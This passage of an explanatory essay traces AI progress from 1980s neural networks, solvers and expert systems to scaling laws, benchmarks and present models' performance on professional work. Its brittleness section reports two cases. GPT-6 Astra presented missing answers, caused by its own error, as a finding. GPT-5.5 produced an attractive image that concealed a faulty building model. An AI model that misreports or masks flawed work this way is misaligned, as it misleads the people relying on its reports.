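In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, it misread 5 per cent of the test digits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and varied the method and the amount of data separately. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) provides materials for students to repeat his experiment.

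Karpathy believed that the original images no longer existed, so he took the same number from a later collection and shrank them to match. He tested each version on about 2,000 other digits:

| Version | Training images | Digits misread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 7,291 | 82 | 4.09% |
| 1989 recipe, more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 7,291 | 32 | 1.59% |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

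He got the largest improvement by shifting the training images by up to one pixel and training for longer, which exposed the network to more variation. Another improvement came from "dropout", which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

The modern methods made training take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. If LeCun's team had known these methods, they could therefore have avoided about 60 per cent of the errors with the computer and images they already had.

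Karpathy's laptop finished the original training in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the workstation. Speed alone did little for accuracy, since the same data and method produce much the same network on any machine. But the extra data would have been hard to use without a faster computer. In the run with 50,000 images, the network processed five million examples, compared with 168,000 in the original. This would have taken about three months at the workstation's speed. A fast computer also lets researchers try many more ideas, which helps them find better methods.

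The last two rows of the table differ by only eight errors, which could be chance. Karpathy also judged his changes on the same digits he used to report the results, which may make the changes he kept look better than they are. Neither problem could plausibly explain a fall from 82 errors to 32. He ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further progress would need a larger network, and so more computing power. The experiment is good evidence that the learning methods of the late 1980s were sound, at least for a task as narrow as reading single digits.

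### Old and new logic solvers

The Fifth Generation project bet on faster machines for logical inference. The closest test of that bet is an experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020). A SAT solver receives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If the solver tries yes for A, the second condition forces C to be yes, the third forces B to be no, and all three hold. ICOT's quasigroup problems can also be written in this form.

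In larger problems, a choice may lead to a contradiction many steps later. Typical solvers in the early 1990s then backtracked, as Prolog does. Since the late 1990s, solvers have also identified which choices caused the contradiction and recorded a new condition, so they don't repeat that combination elsewhere.

Fichte and colleagues gave three old solvers and three new ones the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on computers from 1999 and 2019. The table shows how many they solved:

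| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 problems to the old solvers' average, and new methods alone added 41. Both together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains, so faster computers helped the new methods much more than the old ones.

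Grasp solved only three more problems after 20 years of hardware improvements. One likely reason is that each extra variable can double the number of combinations to search. When it does, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more variables in the same time.

The researchers also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent the methods of different periods. His early-1990s solver, the closest of them to the Fifth Generation period, solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. When another program simplified the problems first, the same solver solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

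The test somewhat favours the newer solvers, because most of the problems came from competitions held years after the old solvers appeared, and only the newer solvers' designers could tune their programs on similar ones. Each solver also used a single processor, whereas ICOT's approach relied on hundreds working in parallel. Even so, the results suggest that faster inference hardware would have brought 1980s programs fairly modest gains without better search methods.

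### Predicting the gain from a larger model

Developers of language models can use scaling laws to estimate the benefit of more computing power before they pay for it. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its error, or "loss", is lower when it gives more probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had mostly trained very small models, and its training schedule made models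 trained on less text look worse than they should have.

Hoffmann and colleagues expressed the loss as a sum of three terms. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recovered much of the data from the colours of a published graph and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is:

```
L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658
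```

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third from the limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their theory by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. For Chinchilla, N^0.3478 is about 5,900, so the size term is 0.081. D^0.3658 is about 27,700, so the text term is 0.075. The predicted loss is 1.97.

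| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

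Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher, and it did so on a wide range of tests. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to existing results. The last two rows show diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the avoidable loss.

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a 2026 reanalysis of the Chinchilla data, again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. But *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula errs when a model is very large or very small for the amount of text. The formula treats the effects of too small a model and too little text as independent, but *Skaling* found that they interact, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports an interaction.

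In one test by Videau and colleagues, the older formula's predictions of the loss of much larger models were off by about 5 per cent, while their own formula's were off by 0.7 per cent. At a loss of 2, an error of 5 per cent is 0.1, roughly twice the improvement that the older formula predicts from ten times Chinchilla's compute. These errors matter because developers now often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes the models cheaper to run.

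Scaling laws are also fits to data, and nobody has derived them from an accepted theory of learning. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticises the Chinchilla formula for having no theoretical basis and recommends replacing it with a neural network that predicts the loss. The exponents can differ greatly between subjects. With the text exponent above, ten times as much data removes 57 per cent of the loss due to limited data. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to particle-physics data and finds an exponent of only 0.059, so ten times as much data would remove about 13 per cent.

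### Lower error and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, which is a poor guide to any one skill. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that Chinchilla would score 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

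Long tasks can make a smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks. At 99 per cent per step it will finish 37 per cent of them, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 90 per cent. Someone who tested only complete tasks might see almost no progress for years and then a great deal. A model can also get better at predicting common phrases without finishing more tasks, if it doesn't improve at the rare step that makes them fail.

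### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

```
R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)
```

R0 is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used. The curve reaches half the possible gain when C equals Cmid, and B sets how steeply it rises. If B is 1, ten times Cmid brings 91 per cent of the gain and a hundred times brings 99 per cent, so compute beyond that can add at most the last 1 per cent.

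The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent. If the curve is right, the less precise version could not have passed 52 per cent with any amount of compute. They also found that some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time and accurately predicted the next 50,000, which is impressive but only a twofold extrapolation.

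Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended their predictions to a hundred times the compute in two computer games. The programs' average scores did not follow a predictable curve, but a rating based on which program scored higher in each game did. In one game, Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, although the overall trend looked smooth. They argue that researchers should not expect a scaling law for every environment.

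Compute can also improve answers while a model is in use, as in reasoning models. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the switch to these models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, though each answer costs much more to produce. A developer can also let a model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. Like reinforcement learning, repeated attempts work best where answers are easy to check.

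In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both then solved more mathematics problems on the first try than before training, but often fewer when given 1,024 tries. On a puzzle called BoxNet, by contrast, one model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one try and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

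After training, that model used fewer strategies per question, but about one in eight of its answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the strategy was new to the model. Training on mathematics also improved some unrelated skills and damaged others, so success in mathematics did not reliably predict performance on other skills.

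### How much comes from better methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. The estimates are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test halves every nine months. The 95 per cent confidence interval is four to 25 months, which means an improvement of between eightfold and 1.4-fold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

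In an influential 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions responsible. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the features together made the model only 7.9 times as efficient, partly because some solved the same problem.

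They then compared two designs at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI reads it from their results as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of 2023 and obtained these gains:

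| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

By this estimate, a few inventions became more valuable as budgets grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that observers could mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for a steady supply of new ones.

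If someone had invented the Transformer in the 1980s, a year-long experiment on a supercomputer, with about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, would have shown a useful advantage over an LSTM, but only a small fraction of its present advantage. Researchers might well have put it aside because the benefits didn't justify the computing time.

The figure of 352 is uncertain, however. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the figure greatly. The experiments support a growing advantage within the tested range much better than they support the exact total.

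Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, tested this by combining model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, unlike those from hardware and methods in the solver experiment.

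All the designs in that experiment were Transformers, so it left out the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. It also used fairly easy test questions and small models, which may benefit more from carefully selected text, so its ratio of 12 to 3.7 probably doesn't hold for AI as a whole. But the experiment shows that selecting better text can matter as much as collecting more.

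### Why rule bases had no comparable curve

A developer can add parameters, text and compute to a language model without redesigning it, and then measure its loss on text it has not seen. The builders of an expert system like XCON could do neither. They could count its rules, but one rule might apply to half of all orders and another only to a single rare cable. A new rule could also interfere with old ones. So when XCON grew from 2,500 rules to 6,200, its builders could not reliably estimate how much the next 1,000 would improve it.

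Someone could have tested XCON on new orders after every 100 rules added and plotted its errors against the number of rules. But adding rules took skilled labour, which does not halve in price every two or three years as computing power does. An expert system's owner could not reduce its errors just by buying ten times the compute, as a neural network's developer can reduce its loss.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

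Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from such cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay the same, so they build in human knowledge to improve results. This often helps at first, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered. Cyc's disappointing results and the success of statistical speech recognition fit his argument.

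Sutton's lesson concerns the direction of research over decades, so it was less useful to people who needed a working program at the time. DEC, for example, had orders to configure in 1980 and could not wait 40 years for language models.

Human ingenuity also remains important within the successful methods. In the solver experiment, new methods helped at least as much as new hardware, and the Transformer seems to have made large budgets far more productive than they would have been with LSTMs. Sutton could fairly reply that both inventions are general ways of using computation, as he recommended, but his lesson does not tell researchers which general method to choose. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, in which new ideas would again matter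 more.

The economist Brad DeLong accepts that scale has kept winning, but suggests in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) that this may hold only for problems that resemble search and learning closely enough. The results on reinforcement learning give his doubt some support, because progress is easiest to predict where a program can score each attempt.

Today's developers still do some of the work that Sutton advised against. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. This resembles knowledge engineering, since people must choose each skill and prepare the exercises. However, people specify the task and how to score it, and the model finds the method through practice. More compute allows more practice in an existing environment, whereas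 it never added a rule to XCON. But if a model needs a new environment for every job, the supply of people who understand those jobs could again limit progress.

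## Which Fifth Generation goals present systems meet

The targets that JIPDEC's committee published in 1981 are a useful test of present AI because the committee could not have chosen them to suit today's language models. Present systems meet or exceed most of them. The committee said much less about how reliable the systems should be or how they should handle unforeseen cases, and present systems have mixed results on both.

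| 1981 goal | Present position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: 100,000 words, 90 per cent accuracy, at most 30 per cent of the human cost | No fixed vocabulary; under a dollar per 1,000 words before editing | Vocabulary yes; cost depends on editing; accuracy has no unit |
| Typewriter operated by voice: 10,000 words | No practical limit on vocabulary; under 3 per cent of words wrong in clear speech | Yes, in good conditions |
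| Question answering: 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in several professional fields | 74.2 per cent on a very hard exam covering many subjects | Range yes; reliability uneven |
| Programs written from a user's description | A program of 535,000 lines rewritten in 11 days | Yes for precisely specified work; otherwise uneven |
| Logical inference: a speed target only | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Far exceeded |
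| Go: amateur "grade 1" | Victory over a leading professional in 2016 | Far exceeded |

### Translation, speech and questions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be parts of words, so it has no fixed vocabulary to compare with the target of 100,000 words. The cost of translation is easier to estimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models on sale, as $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. A text of 1,000 words has about 1,300 tokens, so translating it costs about 6 cents. Even if the model wrote ten times as much while working on the translation, the cost would be about 55 cents.

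A human translator charging 10 cents a word would ask $100 for the same text, and the 1981 target would allow $30. Machine translation now costs so little that nearly all of the $30 could go to a human editor, but an editor charging half the translator's rate would cost $50. Whether present systems meet the target therefore depends on how much checking a text needs. A tourist reading a menu needs none, while a drug company publishing dosage instructions needs a great deal. Models also translate less well into languages with little written material online, because they were trained on less text in them.

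The accuracy of speech recognition depends heavily on the recording. OpenAI's Whisper, which the company released for free in 2022, got fewer than 3 per cent of words wrong when people read aloud clearly, but more than a third wrong in meetings recorded by one distant microphone. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but they still handle noise and overlapping voices less well than the desk dictation the committee wanted.

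For question answering, the committee asked for 10,000 rules. Present models contain no such rules, so exams are a better guide. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When it appeared in January 2025, the best models scored below 10 per cent. In September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 65 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2 per cent, both with software tools. Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 per cent in November.

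An exam score does not show whether a model will answer correctly again if asked the same question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would imply 91 per cent accuracy on a single attempt. More probably, the model gets some questions right every time and others only occasionally, and a user who asks once can't tell which kind of question it is.

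### Mathematical proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He said Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

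The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean dates from 2013, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Here is a much smaller theorem in the language, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
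  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. The next two name the halves of the numbers, so that a is m + m and b is n + n. The last line gives m + n as half of the sum, and `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, confirms it. If a is 6 and b is 10, the halves are 3 and 5, and their sum, 8, is half of 16. If the last line gave m × n instead, Lean would reject the proof, since 15 is not half of 16.

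In a long proof there may be thousands of possible next steps. Finding the right one takes insight, but checking it is mechanical. A learned model suggests promising steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every deduction against the basic rules of logic. The model can be wrong most of the time and still produce a correct proof, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

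Formal logic has returned in a different role from the one ICOT gave it. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, used logic to search for an answer, trying every possibility that the rules allowed. Now a neural network searches for the answer and logic is used to check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as using an older, more literal style of computing than the statistical models whose work it checks.

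The checker also helps train the models. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning from about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean, as Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports. A proof that passed the check counted as a success. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and DeepMind's separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. AlphaProof was slow, partly because it had to prove any known result that Lean's library lacked before using it.

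Lean can only check a proof against the formal statement it is given. If a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis left out a difficult case, a valid proof of it would not settle the real question, so people had to compare the statement with the mathematics. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already had a version, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes as part of a project on the functions involved. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both his statement and his proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved not to accept false proofs.

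A proof can be correct without people understanding it, and Alpöge acknowledged that he did not yet understand all of his. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6 per cent. The shorter version is still far longer than most proofs mathematicians read, but it is a more manageable place for them to start.

The classification of finite simple groups tested a different skill, because mathematicians already had a proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985) described a 15,000-page proof that lists them all. In a Lean community discussion (2024), one member thought it would be "hopeless" to ask people to put the proof into Lean and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. In October 2026, Axiom Math finished putting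 it into Lean in 24 days, using dozens of AI agents directed by its staff. Agents are models that can use software and carry out many steps on their own. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

This was close to knowledge engineering, since it turned what specialists knew into statements that a logic program could use. Axiom's agents also converted the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, from about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Anthropic's agents did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that they proved some 30,300 smaller theorems on the way and used 29,500 of them. Cyc took 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million assertions, though an assertion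 is not equivalent to a line of Lean. The slow work of encoding specialists' knowledge, which defeated so many projects of the 1980s, has largely gone from mathematics. Mathematicians had already written their knowledge down and a computer can check the translation, two advantages that few other subjects have.

### Programming

In 1981 the planners imagined that a user would describe a problem and the computer would write the program. The best-documented large project is a port, which means rewriting an existing program in another language. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he used Claude to rewrite it in 11 days. The new language, Rust, prevents many common memory errors. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, says the computing cost around $165,000. He thought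 three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

Sumner and Claude spent the first three hours working out how to translate each pattern of Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of the model then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it on the assumption that it was wrong. Early on, the copies began overwriting one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses how much this differed from typing a single request.

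Bun already had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million checks, that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version passed them all. Sumner still lists 19 new faults, mostly in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust omits it from the released version of a program, so users' copies never added the file. In another case, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

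DEC had the same experience in 1980, when a test of R1 on 50 orders failed to predict how the program would perform in the factory. The scale of the trouble was very different, though, and the Bun team fixed all 19 faults. Anthropic has used the Rust version in its programming tool since June. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his copy of the tool, which supports Sumner's account. According to Sumner, few users noticed the change, and startup on Linux became 10 per cent faster.

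A port is an unusually favourable case because the old program defines exactly what the new one must do. An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the 1981 vision. An engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a prototype that starts on a laptop, stores files and displays windows. This is impressive compared with the years ICOT spent on PIMOS, but the prototype did not yet have thousands of programmers and users depending on it, as Bun does.

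In ordinary use, describing the problem is often the difficult part. Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. In 1992 Gilles Kahn named people's ability to describe their problems as the main limit on AI. Models can now work from much vaguer descriptions than any system Kahn could have used, but they still guess at what is missing.

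### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers mostly report progress as scores on benchmarks, and a score can rise for reasons other than greater ability. The questions may have appeared in the model's training text, a problem called contamination. OpenAI gave this as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test.

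Test scores also depend on the software around a model, which determines what the model sees and which tools it can use. In an analysis by Epoch AI, changing only this software moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Another model scored around 80 per cent on a science test through some online providers and below 40 per cent through others, partly because faulty connections returned empty or shortened answers. Comparisons between companies' models can also use different numbers of tasks. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113.

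ARC-AGI-3 was meant to avoid contamination by presenting unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. According to MindStudio, a software company, the adapted setup, which OpenAI also used for GPT-6 Astra, carries the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. This may be closer to how people use the product, but it is unfair to compare the result with those of models tested on the standard setup. Even the lower score is strong evidence against the idea that present models can only repeat what they have seen. The higher score means that the test can no longer measure further progress, which researchers call saturation.

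Many benchmarks have defects. In October 2026 Epoch AI reviewed eight, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A sound benchmark can still mislead readers about whether a model can do a job, because its designers usually choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI points out that even tests based on valuable professional work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that a model could do the whole job.

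### Performance on paid and professional work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to actual jobs. It consists of 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, that clients paid freelancers to do in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and count the projects in which the agent's is at least as good.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed to that standard |
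|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The best agent at the launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure covers only 218 of the projects, but it would still be 14.6 per cent if Fable 5 had failed all the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The rise since the launch is far too large for such details to explain. Yet the best system fails more than half the time on work that a competent freelancer completed. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), a researcher on the project gives the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

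Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece. The paper also warns that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

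*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. This difference is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of usefulness. Epoch AI is a single small organisation with unusual work, so the exact percentages would differ elsewhere.

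Models also perform unevenly on other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 specialised fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that models can't yet do AI research by themselves.

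### Old and new brittleness

Some present failures look much like those of expert systems. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. MYCIN's advice on cholera was a comparable mistake, because both programs reasoned from the data they had and missed a fact that would have changed the conclusion.

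Game-playing programs have also failed abruptly in unfamiliar positions. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. He won by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a threat an ordinary club player would have noticed. Another program had found the weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly. Few human opponents play this way, so KataGo's training had not prepared it for the tactic.

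Expert systems usually failed when a case fell outside their narrow subject. Present models can attempt almost any task on a computer, and they fail more often at judgement, at long tasks where one error spoils the result, and at recognising what matters to the person who asked. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* similarly observes that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts and have become harder to describe.

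The faults of present systems can also be harder to detect. In one architecture project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although its three-dimensional model was still faulty. A client would have had to open the model in the right software to find the faults. XCON did not produce misleading pictures that hid errors such as a missing cable. When researchers tried using AI to grade the projects, it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. Training a model to earn high scores can encourage misleading work, because work that only looks right may score just as well.

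The systems differ most in how they improve. XCON's staff had to correct it rule by rule, whereas a developer can improve a model on thousands of tasks at once by training it further, without knowing what it will get wrong. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. The game deals different cards and opponents each time, so memorising moves would not have been enough.

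Further training does not improve everything equally, as GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged average on Epoch AI's tasks shows. Until a model is reliable enough at a task, someone has to check each result, which can take much of the time saved. Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate basic charts in their daily work but still design the more complicated graphics themselves.

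## Whether robots can now do what the servicer was meant to do

NASA wanted the Flight Telerobotic Servicer to assemble the space station's frame, replace equipment boxes and connect cables in orbit, at first under an astronaut's control and later with growing independence. Robots on the International Space Station now regularly replace equipment boxes under the direction of people on the ground, but astronauts still do much of the assembly and cable work.

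### Dextre on the space station

Dextre, the Canadian manipulator that took over the servicer's work, reached orbit in 2008, eleven years later than planned. Canadarm2, the station's 17-metre arm, can carry Dextre to a worksite.

Dextre replaced its first piece of defective equipment, a circuit-breaker box, in August 2011, according to the Canadian Space Agency (2011). Astronauts had previously done such jobs on spacewalks. Stephen Clark (2011) reported in *Canadian robot completes first maintenance task* that engineers in Houston controlled the work, which took two days. NASA had estimated that replacing a power unit with the servicer would take 50 minutes. The two jobs were not identical, and this was Dextre's first attempt, but the difference suggests that work in orbit can take much longer than estimated.

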